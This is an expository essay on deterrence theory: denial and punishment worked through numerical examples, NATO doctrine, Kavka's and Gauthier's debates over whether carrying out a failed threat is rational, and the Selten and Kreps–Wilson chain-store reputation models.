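Schelling came close to the concept of denial when he allowed that threatening a forcible action can sometimes be effective by itself. But he meant actions so violent that people fear the violence, whereas denial can deter a burglar who fears only wasting his time.

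The usage in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* is closer to Schelling's. Its "defensive" doctrines deny an adversary his objective, while its "deterrent" doctrines punish him, increasing his losses without regard to reducing one's own. Snyder's "deterrence" covers both denial and punishment.

### An attack in numbers

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing a province. The attack succeeds with probability 0.6, and the attacker loses 2 whether it succeeds or not, so its average gain from attacking is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. It would gain 0 by staying at home, so it attacks.

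If the defender builds fortifications that cut the chance of success to 0.15, the attack is worth 0.15 × 10 − 2 = −0.5, and the attacker does better to stay at home. Any chance of success below 0.2 would have been low enough, so defences don't have to be perfect. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Concordiam's review of a recent book on denial, attributes the same point to the book's editors.

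Punishment leaves the chance of success at 0.6. Suppose the defender threatens to inflict a harm of 20 whether or not the attack succeeds. If the attacker thinks the defender will do so with probability p, the attack is worth 4 − 20p to the attacker. This is negative when p is above 0.2, the attacker's critical risk.

Denial and punishment can support each other. Weaker fortifications that cut the chance of success only to 0.4 leave the attack worth 2 to the attacker, so they don't deter him by themselves. But because he now has less to gain, the punishment of 20 deters him if he thinks it more than 10 per cent likely.

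| Chance that the attack succeeds | Value of the attack without punishment | Probability at which a punishment of 20 deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | Above 20 per cent |
| 0.4 | 2 | Above 10 per cent |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Above 2.5 per cent |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | No punishment needed |

These results depend heavily on how much the attacker wants the province. If it is worth 20 to him, attacking the strong fortifications is still worth 0.15 × 20 − 2 = 1, so he attacks even though he expects to fail. Adding a punishment of 20 would stop him if he thought it more than 5 per cent likely. Strategists often link denial to punishment because a highly motivated challenger may accept a high likelihood of failure, according to the editors quoted in per Concordiam.

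Deterrence also depends on the value of not attacking. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, treats deterrence as a comparison between the expected value of defiance and that of compliance. Denial reduces the benefits of defiance and punishment increases its harms, but restraint can also harm a leader, for example through a backlash from supporters. If backing down were worth −1 to an insecure government, it would prefer an attack worth −0.5. To deter that attack, the fortifications would have to reduce its chance of success to below 0.1.

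Yamashita uses another formula, from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B.

Here p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the attacker's costs and expected damage, and B is the benefit of the attack. The critical risk is therefore B/(B + C + R), the same form as in Schelling's game. In both, the attacker gets the benefit only if the defender does not retaliate. That assumption suits a response that also takes back the province, but under pure punishment the attacker may suffer and still keep it. With a benefit of 10 and total harm of 20, George's formula gives a critical risk of one third, but the critical risk for an attacker who was certain to win and keep the province would be one half. A planner who applied the formula to pure punishment would think a threat sufficient when it was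 too weak.

### Why denial is easier to believe

Yamashita also compares the two threats, drawing on Snyder's 1959 monograph. The defender is generally unlikely to carry out a threat of punishment, which would do great damage, but likely to carry out a threat of denial, which would do little. Yamashita attributes the low probability of punishment to the scale of the destruction and to the chance that the attacker will strike back just as hard. The attacker can also estimate the damage from denial more easily, because governments publish a good deal about their conventional forces.

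The main reason is that the defender would want to resist once the attack has begun. Suppose the province is worth 10 to the defender as well, and fighting for it means a loss of 3. Giving it up means a loss of 10. Resisting behind strong fortifications means a loss of 3 plus a 15 per cent chance of losing the province, or 4.5 on average. The defender therefore prefers to resist, and the attacker can work this out in advance. The plan to resist is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium without any deposit or burnt bridge, and in Schelling's vocabulary announcing it is only a warning.

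If the province has already fallen, retaliating would add 9 to the defender's loss of 10 and recover nothing. A defender that relies on retaliation therefore has to find a way to bind itself to carrying out the threat, whereas one that relies on denial mostly has to show that its forces exist and can fight.

Denial also makes it easier to show what will trigger the response. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) points out that physical contact with the invading army sets off the resistance. A tripwire force is meant to activate retaliation from elsewhere, so the attacker can still doubt whether the retaliation will come. Denial forces have to be strong enough to make victory difficult where they stand.

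But resisting may not be the defender's best choice if the invader threatens to punish it. If the punishment would add 8 to the defender's losses, resisting would mean losing 12.5 on average, compared with 10 for giving up the province. Schelling noted that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but he attributed the Danes' submission to the Germans' successful threat of violence. Even denial therefore sometimes needs a commitment to keep fighting, which standing orders like the Norwegian and Swiss ones can help provide.

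An attacker may also believe that the defender will fight but doubt that it can win. Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson, in *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence*, summarise earlier work as finding that attackers tend to doubt a defender's capability when it threatens denial and its willingness when it threatens punishment. Schelling's contrast helps to explain the doubts about capability. Opposing strengths can cancel each other, so an attacker who brings more tanks may raise his chance of success from 0.15 back to 0.4. His power to hurt does not cancel the defender's, although it may make the defender less willing to hurt him. Credibility alone therefore can't settle which method works better in practice. Robert Pape later argued for denial, based on the record of bombing campaigns.

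### How defences can strengthen or weaken a threat of punishment

In the numerical example, partial denial helped because p stayed the same when the defender built fortifications. Snyder recognised that defences could also raise or lower p. This was a practical problem at the time for NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and Western European countries.

In January 1954, the United States announced a policy of massive retaliation, relying on its nuclear superiority to deter the much larger Soviet armies in Europe. From the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union deployed bombers that could reach the United States, and in October 1957 it launched Sputnik. Europeans began to doubt that an American president would risk his own country's cities to protect theirs.

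According to Yamashita, Snyder thought that forces in Europe could make the American threat more believable. American troops on the border could act as a tripwire. Forces strong enough to prevent a quick occupation would also help, because nuclear punishment after the territory had fallen would be unlikely to make the Soviets leave. (The threat would by then have become one of compellence.) Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield, could also make the threat more credible if NATO tied them to the American strategic force, because fighting with them could easily grow into a general war.

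But if NATO reserved those weapons for a limited war, the Soviets might conclude that the United States meant to keep the fighting in Europe. A very large conventional army could have the same effect, since it would suggest that the alliance wanted to avoid using strategic nuclear weapons at all. In Yamashita's account of the argument, expanding NATO's ground forces could strengthen the nuclear threat up to 40 divisions but weaken it beyond that. A long conventional war would also give leaders time to discuss using nuclear weapons and become wary of it.

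European governments raised a similar objection after 1962, when the United States proposed "flexible response", a strategy of meeting a conventional attack with conventional forces first and escalating if they were not enough. They worried that stronger armies would make nuclear retaliation less credible and a war confined to Europe more likely. They were also short of money. NATO adopted the strategy in December 1967, after a compromise in which the allies added some divisions and moved the defence line forward to West Germany's eastern border.

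Defence limits the damage when deterrence fails, but West Germany would have been the battlefield, and even a successful defence would have left much of it in ruins. Its government therefore cared more about avoiding a war than about being able to win one. It did not want the Soviets to have time to calculate the risks of an attack, and it opposed delaying the first use of nuclear weapons.

Di Lonardo and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a game-theoretic model. A leader who is unwilling to retaliate can deter attacks only by strengthening his defences, so an enemy may take heavy spending on defences as a sign that he lacks resolve. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the attacker at first puts the chance of punishment at 25 per cent. The attack is worth 4 − 0.25 × 20 = −1, so he does not attack. The defender then builds the weaker fortifications, which reduce the attack's value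 before punishment to 2. If the attacker infers from this that the chance of punishment is only 5 per cent, the attack is worth 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1, so he now attacks, and the spending has made the defender less safe. This could not have happened with the strong fortifications, which deter without any punishment. The danger arises when a defender can't be sure how well his investment will work, and this uncertainty is a condition of the model's result.

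### What remains when deterrence fails

The claim that a threat is valuable only if nobody has to carry it out holds fully for pure punishment. Schelling observed that killing a hundred million Soviet citizens would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the United States planned to do it afterwards. Retaliation might protect a reputation or satisfy a wish for revenge, but otherwise it only adds to the losses.

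The claim holds only partly for denial. If the defender in the example has to fight behind its strong fortifications, deterrence has failed, but the defender still keeps the province 85 per cent of the time and loses 4.5 on average instead of 10. Its forces are still most valuable when the attacker stays away, because the defender then loses nothing.

The difference between denial and punishment matters most when the defender may face an opponent whom no available threat would stop. Punishing such an opponent harms the defender and gains it nothing, which is why Schelling's fractional threats keep the probability of punishment low. Fortifications still reduce an undeterrable attacker's chance of success, even though they did not affect his decision to attack. A government unsure whether its enemy can be deterred therefore has an extra reason to buy defences rather than weapons useful only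 for punishment. But it may not be able to afford them, because hurting a strong enemy may be much cheaper than stopping it.

### Where denial ends and punishment begins

Snyder conceded that the distinction between the two functions is not perfectly sharp. An attacker who meets resistance usually loses soldiers and equipment, and these losses may deter him more than the prospect of failure. In the example, suppose the defender leaves the chance of success at 0.6 but raises the attacker's losses from 2 to 6.5. The attack is then worth 6 − 6.5 = −0.5, the same as against the strong fortifications, so the attacker is deterred even though he would probably win.

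Some definitions of denial already include this case. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes that credits the distinction to Snyder, defines denial as convincing an adversary that an attack won't succeed with anything close to acceptable losses. The American Interest likewise includes the defender's ability to inflict substantial pain, though while defending, not by counter-attacking.

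One can try to separate the cases by the defender's reason for inflicting losses. Killing soldiers to halt their advance would be denial, and killing them to make the war unbearable at home would be punishment. But the same battle can serve both purposes. Schelling asked how to classify the German offensive at Verdun in 1916. It was brute force if the Germans meant to eliminate the French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if they meant to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unendurable to France. Motives in war are often mixed, so a rule based on them will leave many cases undecided.

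Weapon type doesn't separate denial from punishment either. Yamashita takes Snyder's denial to rely mainly on conventional forces and his punishment on strategic nuclear weapons, but adds that newer non-nuclear weapons might also be used to punish. Nuclear weapons can also be used for denial, by stopping an advancing army from taking ground.

*Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik, 2023) instead identifies denial by its effect on the enemy's armed forces. A summary from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, defines it as a strategy for frustrating an adversary's military power, which it can do by eliminating capabilities, paralysing operations, degrading tactical performance or reducing the strategic effect of the enemy's actions. Destroying an attacker's tanks fits this definition, but it also imposes a loss on him.

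*Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023) accepts that costs play a significant part in denial and proposes sorting threats instead by whether the defender would use offensive or non-offensive means, and whether it would use them before or after the unwanted act. Bombing an invader's cities in retaliation is offensive and comes afterwards, while building a wall is non-offensive and comes before. Bombing the invader's landing craft in port is offensive but comes before the invasion. In Snyder's terms, it would belong with the wall if it prevented the landing, although the attacker would probably see a large difference.

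The proposal to sort threats by means and timing is also useful for sabotage. A state that threatens to wreck a rival's unfinished weapons plant threatens both to waste the rival's money and to keep it from getting the weapon. Recent proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage also combine the two. Sorting by means and timing makes it unnecessary to decide which loss deters the rival, but the timing depends on what the state is trying to prevent. The sabotage comes before the unwanted act if the state objects to the use of the weapon. If it objects to the building of the plant, the act has already begun, and the state has to carry out the sabotage to stop the work.

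## Whether it is rational to carry out a failed threat, 1978 to 1994

Suppose the coercer in the numerical game has made a sincere threat and the target has refused anyway. No deposit, machine or standing order forces the coercer to punish. The two will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, so the coercer has no reputation to protect. Punishing would give the coercer −9 and relenting would give it 0, so under a subgame-perfect plan it would relent. From the late 1970s, philosophers argued about whether the advantage of being willing to punish can make the punishment itself rational, usually using nuclear retaliation as their example.

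### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat would work if the nation meant it, but spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

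Kavka called this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
- This intention would very likely deter the offence.
- The offence and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do roughly as much as the offence or less.
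- If the offence occurred, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to respond as he had threatened.

Kavka added the moral assumption that, when enough is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. He applied it only to preventing disasters that involve serious injustice, and only to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Even people who think such killing is always wrong could accept this limited assumption, because forming an intention does not itself kill anyone.

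It follows that the nation is right to form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle is hard to give up, because we think a man whose murder plan fails only because the victim has a heart attack is as bad as a murderer. But most intentions matter because they lead to the intended act, whereas a deterrent intention that works prevents the occasion for the act from arising. A person can want to have such an intention without wanting to carry it out. Kavka argued that we have to consider its effect on other people when judging it, and that the principle leaves this out.

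His second paradox is that a rational and morally good person can't form the intention to retaliate, even though forming it would be right. Such a person knows that they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Being moral, they accept those reasons, and their intentions follow them because they are also rational.

Kavka's third paradox is that a defender may therefore be right to corrupt himself. Strategists had already suggested handing retaliation to a vengeful agent or an automatic machine. Kavka pointed out that the defender could instead rely on his own future self to retaliate, by undergoing something, such as re-education, that he expected to make him vengeful. By the same argument, someone who is already vengeful might be wrong to reform. Kavka also noticed that we are inclined to admire most the person who sincerely tries but fails to corrupt himself to prevent a disaster.

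### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka asked whether it is really impossible to intend to do something that one expects to have no reason to do, using a case that involves no threat or moral question. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you may then change your mind about drinking.

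A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you would gladly drink the toxin if you had to. But you can foresee at midnight that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking won't change this. If you plan to take the money and then change your mind, you don't intend to drink.

The contract also forbids you to sign away your fortune to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, hire a killer to enforce the plan, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. The first two are commitments of the kind Schelling recommended, since they would give you a new reason to drink. Without these methods, you can only tell yourself that you will drink it.

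Kavka concluded that we can't intend whatever we like, because our reasons for acting constrain our intentions just as evidence constrains our beliefs. He allowed for exceptions, such as people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. For everyone else, making a threat in a single encounter, without a commitment to follow through, raises the same difficulty. The coercer has every reason to intend to punish, but can foresee that it would have no reason to punish if the threat failed.

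### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier denied that the coercer would have no reason to punish. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that if it was rational to adopt the plan, it is rational to carry it out. Applied to the numerical game, with a sincere threat that fails 5 per cent of the time, his argument runs as follows:

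1. If the coercer makes no threat, the target refuses and the coercer gets 0. A sincere threat is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5 on average.
2. The target would see through a bluff, so the coercer has to intend to punish to get this benefit.
3. Forming the intention serves the coercer's aims best, so forming it is rational.
4. If forming an intention was rational, acting on it is rational too, provided that the circumstances are the ones the coercer had in mind and its original reasoning still looks sound.
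5. The target refuses. The coercer had allowed for this possibility, so it is rational for it to punish and lose 9.

Given these payoffs, a threat with more than a 10 per cent chance of failing isn't worth making, so the coercer would have no reason to carry it out.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Gauthier defended it by criticizing the usual view, on which a rational agent always chooses whatever will be best from that moment on. Such an agent can't make a sincere threat, or even a sincere promise that will later be inconvenient to keep, so it does worse by its own standards than an agent that sticks to its plans. Gauthier thought a theory of rationality should not defeat the aims it is supposed to serve.

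### The objection that the act now brings only harm

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), accepted most of this but rejected the fourth step. Gauthier had claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, since forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are two different acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong. He wrote that, sadly, the right act of forming the intention may cause the wrong act of retaliating.

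Lewis considered another argument for Gauthier's position. On this argument, a coercer can't form an intention just by muttering "I shall". The coercer would have to acquire a desire to punish, and punishing would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that this would make the punishment rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire might fit badly with everything else the coercer wanted. A desire strong enough to outweigh the other losses would turn the threat into a warning.

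The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) similarly objected that it may be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to cause ourselves to have it, yet irrational to act on it. He added that different dispositions may be in our interests at different times. In the example, being disposed to punish is worth 0.5 to the coercer before the target chooses. After a refusal, it is worth −9, while being disposed to relent is worth 0. If we judge acts by the dispositions behind them, the coercer seems to have reason to change its disposition as soon as the threat fails. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) discusses an earlier version of this objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej.

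Gauthier could answer that a coercer ready to change its disposition after a refusal could never have made the threat sincerely. This is true, but it explains only why the coercer wanted to be the sort of agent that punishes, not what it would achieve by punishing now. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if earlier commitments guaranteed that the threat would be carried out. In that case, the coercer has no decision left to make after the refusal.

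### Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier himself withdrew the argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He still thought a rational person could keep an inconvenient promise, but he no longer thought the same of carrying out a threat. His example of a promise, which he called an "assurance", comes from David Hume. In it, my crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if you expect my help in return. But I'm about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me I have nothing to gain by helping you.

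Suppose your help is worth 5 to me and I would lose 3 by helping you in return. Once you have helped me, I end up with 2 if I keep my word and 5 if I break it. If I had given no assurance, you would not have helped and I would have 0. Gauthier now held that it is rational to keep an assurance if doing so leaves me better off than never having given one, even if I could have given a better one. If I offer $100 for something worth that much to me and later learn that you would have taken $50, I should still pay. But if I carelessly promise to meet you when I need the time to prepare for an important interview, I should break the promise.

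| | Payoff from following through | Payoff from going back on it | Payoff from never having made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance to help with the harvest | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Threat in the numerical game | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The threat fails Gauthier's test because punishing leaves the coercer worse off than if it had never threatened. Someone who gives an assurance usually has to keep it after the other party has done what it was meant to make him do, whereas a coercer has to decide whether to carry out a threat after the target has refused. Gauthier had come to think that a rational agent must take the refusal into account, even if its original estimate of the chance of success was reasonable.

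By the same test, you should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier argued that you would be willing to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube ready to pour the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink it would get you the same money without the unpleasant night. But the straps would still hold you in the morning, whereas Kavka's puzzle is about how you could keep to a decision once you knew the money was already in the bank.

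The revision also has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrated with another harvest example. Exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to me and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Without your help I get 5. Giving and keeping an assurance is worth 6.4 on average, so I would like to give one. But if I am unlucky, keeping it leaves me worse off than if I had never given it, so by Gauthier's test I should break it. You can foresee this, and an assurance that I will keep only if I'm lucky is worth 8 to you, less than the 9 you get without me. You therefore don't help, and we both lose the benefit of exchanging help.

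To allow for such risks, Gauthier let an agent judge a whole policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a rival cuts its prices. Suppose a coercer with a similar policy makes twenty threats like the one in the numerical game, and nineteen succeed. If it punishes the one refusal, it ends up with 19 − 9 = 10, compared with 0 if it had never adopted the policy. Gauthier concluded that punishing could be rational here, even though retaliation in the particular case was a net loss after counting its effect on reputation.

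A policy could not justify what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed. If the threatener lost 1,000 instead of 9 by carrying out the one punishment, nineteen successes could not make up for it. A rational agent therefore can't sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail. This seems to rule out the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation, the case where a defence of carrying out failed threats was most wanted.

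Lewis's objection also applies to the policy argument. The coercer keeps its nineteen earlier gains whether or not it punishes the twentieth target, so those gains are no reason to lose another 9. Gauthier also suspected that threat policies might make sense only against people who are less than fully rational, since a rational target might adopt a policy of resisting threats. MacIntosh later compared Gauthier's two theories and argued that neither makes threats or assurances rational.

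### Threatening the innocent

Many critics of nuclear deterrence objected to the intention behind it, arguing that if massacring civilians is wrong, so is being ready to do it, even if the threat keeps the peace. Anthony Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* divides those who reject all-out nuclear war but defend the deterrent into two groups. Some think certain limited uses of nuclear weapons could be legitimate. Others defend having the weapons while agreeing that nobody should ever use them.

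The first position faces a difficulty that Jeff McMahan describes in *Deterrence and Deontology*. Virtually every use of nuclear weapons that strategists consider realistic would either fail to spare civilians or do harm out of proportion to its purpose, often because it might escalate. But the possibility of escalation also makes a threat of limited use frightening enough to deter.

The main reply to the moral objection is that the threat prevents the harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people, and a sincere threat would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. If retaliation would kill another 100 million, the threat cuts expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million. With figures like these, refusing to threaten looks like putting one's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives.

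The totals don't show who would die. The threat mainly protects the defender's own citizens, but retaliation would kill mostly people who had no part in the attack. Lewis argued that most Soviet citizens obeyed their government out of fear and were its victims too. He accepted that if the American deterrent fitted Kavka's description, the people who staffed it would be both benefactors of their country and ready to commit a terrible massacre. He thought both judgments were correct and saw no need for an overall verdict. But he called the supposed nuclear case "completely bogus" and thought the paradox had nothing to do with deterrence as the United States practised it.

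Some philosophers hold that a legitimate threat can justify the act that follows. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin maintained that carrying out a permissible threat needs no separate justification. Anyone who is certain that the massacre would be wrong can instead conclude that the threat was never permissible. Claire Finkelstein gave a more modest example in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999). A parent may be entitled to take something from a child after a fair warning, though taking it without one would have been wrong. But the child heard the warning and could have obeyed it, whereas the civilians in a city that a government threatens to destroy usually can't decide whether their leaders will attack.

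### What follows for a bluff

A coercer whose bluff fails in a single encounter simply relents and loses nothing, so the average value of a bluff in the numerical game is its chance of success. A sincere threat that fails 5 per cent of the time has an average value of 0.5, so it is better than a bluff only if the bluff would fail more than half the time. Kavka expected bluffing to be generally promising, and so thought that special deterrent situations would be rare. The exceptions he mentioned were poor liars, groups that make decisions collectively, and defenders whose opponents know them well. He also suggested bluffing while trying to acquire the real intention.

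If a bluff would work, neither Kavka nor Lewis gives the coercer any reason to sincerely intend to carry out its threat. If a bluff wouldn't work, they think the coercer should form that intention if it can, but should not act on it if the threat fails. This advice is awkward to follow, because a coercer that plans in advance to relent is bluffing. To form a sincere intention, it would have to become an agent that would carry out the failed threat despite the advice not to.

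In 1984 Gauthier held that a bluffer whose threat fails should relent, but that a coercer that made the same threat sincerely and rationally should carry it out. In 1994 he held that a rational agent's threat in a single encounter can only be a bluff, and that a target that knows this will refuse to comply.

Bluffing might also seem to escape the moral objection, since a bluffer deceives people but does not intend to kill anyone. But a government can't bluff without that intention as easily as an individual can. Even if a president has privately decided never to retaliate, missile crews who don't know this may still sincerely intend to fire when ordered.

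## Reputation, signals and threats that get carried out, 1978 to 1997

Most coercers expect to make more than one threat. A shop that starts a price war against a new competitor loses money, but other possible competitors are watching and may stay away. In 1978 Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection, published an example in which backward induction implies that the shop should never fight, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few competitors to discourage the rest.

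### Selten's twenty towns

A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and these competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. When a competitor enters, the chain store either shares the market or starts a price war.

| Outcome in one town | Chain store's payoff | Competitor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
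| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor enters and the chain store shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the chain store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

This has the same structure as the threat game, with entry as the refusal and the price war as the punishment. With only one town, the chain store would share the market, and the competitor would foresee this and enter.

With twenty towns, backward induction starts from the last. The chain store has no later competitors to deter there, so it shares, and the twentieth competitor enters whatever has happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep the twentieth competitor out, so the chain store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all twenty competitors enter, and the chain store always shares and earns 40.

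Selten accepted the logic but did not expect well-informed people to act on it. He called this conflict the chain-store paradox and explained it by the limits of human reasoning. In his view, people may work out the rational solution and still follow routine or imagination when they act. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, describes what might happen instead of the rational solution. Seven competitors enter and each meets a price war, which makes the next nine stay out. The chain store earns nothing in the first seven towns and 45 in the next nine, already more than the 40 it would get by always sharing. If the first seven competitors had expected this, they would have stayed out too.

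Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, observe that the induction requires the next competitor to be certain that the chain store will share the market, even if it has fought every previous competitor. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed treating each player as a decision-maker who assigns subjective probabilities to everyone's later moves. Early price wars can then deter entry, but the analyst has to supply the probabilities.

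### A small chance that the chain store likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, derived the competitors' expectations from a small doubt about the chain store's preferences. With probability p, the chain store is "strong", meaning it does better by fighting a competitor than by sharing the market. Otherwise it is "weak" and has preferences like those in Selten's game. Only the chain store knows which it is.

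They also simplified the payoffs. A competitor gets 0 by staying out, *b* if he enters and the chain store shares, and *b* − 1 if it fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. If he expects a fight with probability π, entering is worth *b* − π on average, so *b* is his critical risk. A weak chain store gets *a* if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares and −1 if it fights. In the main version *a* is greater than 1, so the gain from deterring one competitor exceeds the loss from one price war.

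In the last town, a weak chain store will share, so the competitor faces a fight only if the store is strong. He stays out if *p* is greater than *b*.

In the second-to-last town, a weak chain store may want to fight so that the last competitor will think it strong. If p is below *b*, in equilibrium a weak store fights just often enough that a price war raises the last competitor's estimate of p to exactly *b*, which leaves him indifferent between entering and staying out. If weak stores always fought, he would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway. If they never fought, a price war would prove that the store was strong, and every weak store would then want to start one.

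Let *F* be the total probability of a fight in the second-to-last town, counting both kinds of store. A strong store always fights, so by Bayes' rule a store that has just fought is strong with probability *p*/*F*. Setting this equal to *b* gives *F* = *p*/*b*. The second-to-last competitor stays out if *F* is greater than *b*, which happens when *p* is greater than *b*². Repeating the argument for earlier towns gives a threshold of *b*ⁿ when *n* towns remain, including the current one.

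| Towns remaining | Chance of a strong store needed to deter (*b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 25 per cent |
| 3 | 12.5 per cent |
| 4 | 6.25 per cent |
| 10 | About 0.1 per cent |

A competitor might stay out of the last town only if there were at least an even chance that the store was strong. With ten towns left, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong store is enough to keep that same competitor out.

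Suppose there are twenty towns, *b* is 0.5 and p starts at 10 per cent. The first seventeen competitors stay out. With three towns left, it would take a p of 12.5 per cent to deter the eighteenth, so he enters. A strong store then fights, and a weak one fights a third of the time, so the overall chance of a price war is 40 per cent. After a price war, the next competitor puts the chance of a strong store at 25 per cent, which is exactly his threshold. If the store shares, everyone knows that it is weak and the last two competitors enter.

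Kreps and Wilson add that the competitors don't have to doubt the store's payoffs. Each may know that the store is weak but be unsure whether the others know. The store then has a reason to fight to protect its reputation with the others, and a competitor who realises this stays out.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the chain store loses by fighting in any single market. Its competitors think there is a small probability that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone or of sharing with everyone. As this probability shrinks towards zero, price wars become very rare, but the threat of one still deters. Trockel wanted a solution with no doubt about the payoffs. He had the store secretly choose its response before each competitor moved, and argued that a reputation for fighting is then consistent with everyone being fully rational.

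### When carrying out a threat pays

Suppose the first of the twenty competitors enters by mistake, and *a* is 2. If a weak store shares, everyone learns that it is weak, and it earns nothing from then on. If it fights, it loses 1 but keeps the next sixteen competitors out, which is worth 32, so fighting is its best move after the refusal. The plan to fight is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the store hasn't had to bind itself to it.

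Kreps and Wilson therefore call the immediate cost of a price war a worthwhile investment. This qualifies the rule that a threat has failed once the coercer carries it out. The threat failed to deter the competitor who entered, but punishing him makes the same threat more likely to deter others. Lewis's objection to Gauthier's policy argument doesn't apply here, because the store fights for future gains, not for gains it has already collected.

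The investment pays only under certain conditions. Milgrom and Roberts allow for some competitors whose alternatives are so poor that they will enter even if they are sure of a price war. Call their share *q*, and let *d* be the value now of a unit of profit in the next period. If keeping one competitor out is worth 1 and a price war costs *c*, fighting pays over a long series of encounters when

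*c* < *d*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

In the numerical threat game, compliance was worth 1 to the coercer and punishing reduced its payoff by 9, so punishing to protect a reputation is worthwhile only if *d*(1 − *q*) is greater than 0.9. If *d* is 0.95, the coercer should give up the reputation once more than about 5 per cent of future targets would refuse regardless. Even a coercer that did not discount the future could tolerate only 10 per cent. Carrying out a threat that would destroy the coercer can't be an investment, because there would be no later encounters to benefit from.

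Milgrom and Roberts suggest some commercial examples. When Procter & Gamble began selling Folger's coffee in the eastern United States, it met fierce price wars with Maxwell House, and these may have influenced its decision not to enter the New York market. Early in the twentieth century, government studies in Britain and the United States found that established shipping lines had often used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers' prices. Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants or just the ones they were fighting.

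Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that their result depended heavily on its assumptions. In their model, a single act of sharing destroys the store's reputation for good, which makes the reputation more valuable. They also suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt to start from, and they thought that nothing in game theory could help with the choice. Their model shows that carrying out a threat can be rational, but researchers disagree about the empirical question of whether governments judge one another by how they acted in earlier disputes.

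### When both sides have a reputation

In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single competitor can enter repeatedly, and he too may be strong, meaning that he gains by entering even if the store responds with a price war. A weak competitor can then stay in the market, and a weak store can keep fighting, in order to seem strong.

The store and its competitor each have to decide how long to hold out. In a continuous-time version of the model, a weak store loses 1 per unit of time while the fight goes on, and gains *a* for each remaining unit if the competitor gives in. If *a* is 2 and ten units remain, winning is worth 20, so the store is willing to continue if the competitor is giving in at a rate of about 5 per cent per unit of time. A weak competitor with *b* at 0.5 loses 0.5 per unit and would gain 5 by winning, so he is willing to continue if the store is giving in at about 10 per cent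 per unit.

Two weak players can therefore punish each other for a long time, even though each would have done better to give in at the start. The longer the fight continues, the more each suspects that the other is strong. Kreps and Wilson compare this to a price war and to the game of chicken. Such a fight requires both players to have a lasting interest in their reputations. A competitor who will be in the market only once has little reason to take losses for a reputation he will never use.

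### Why rational parties don't settle first

In these price wars, the two firms waste money they could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found the same puzzle in war. Both states would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting, however large the expected gains.

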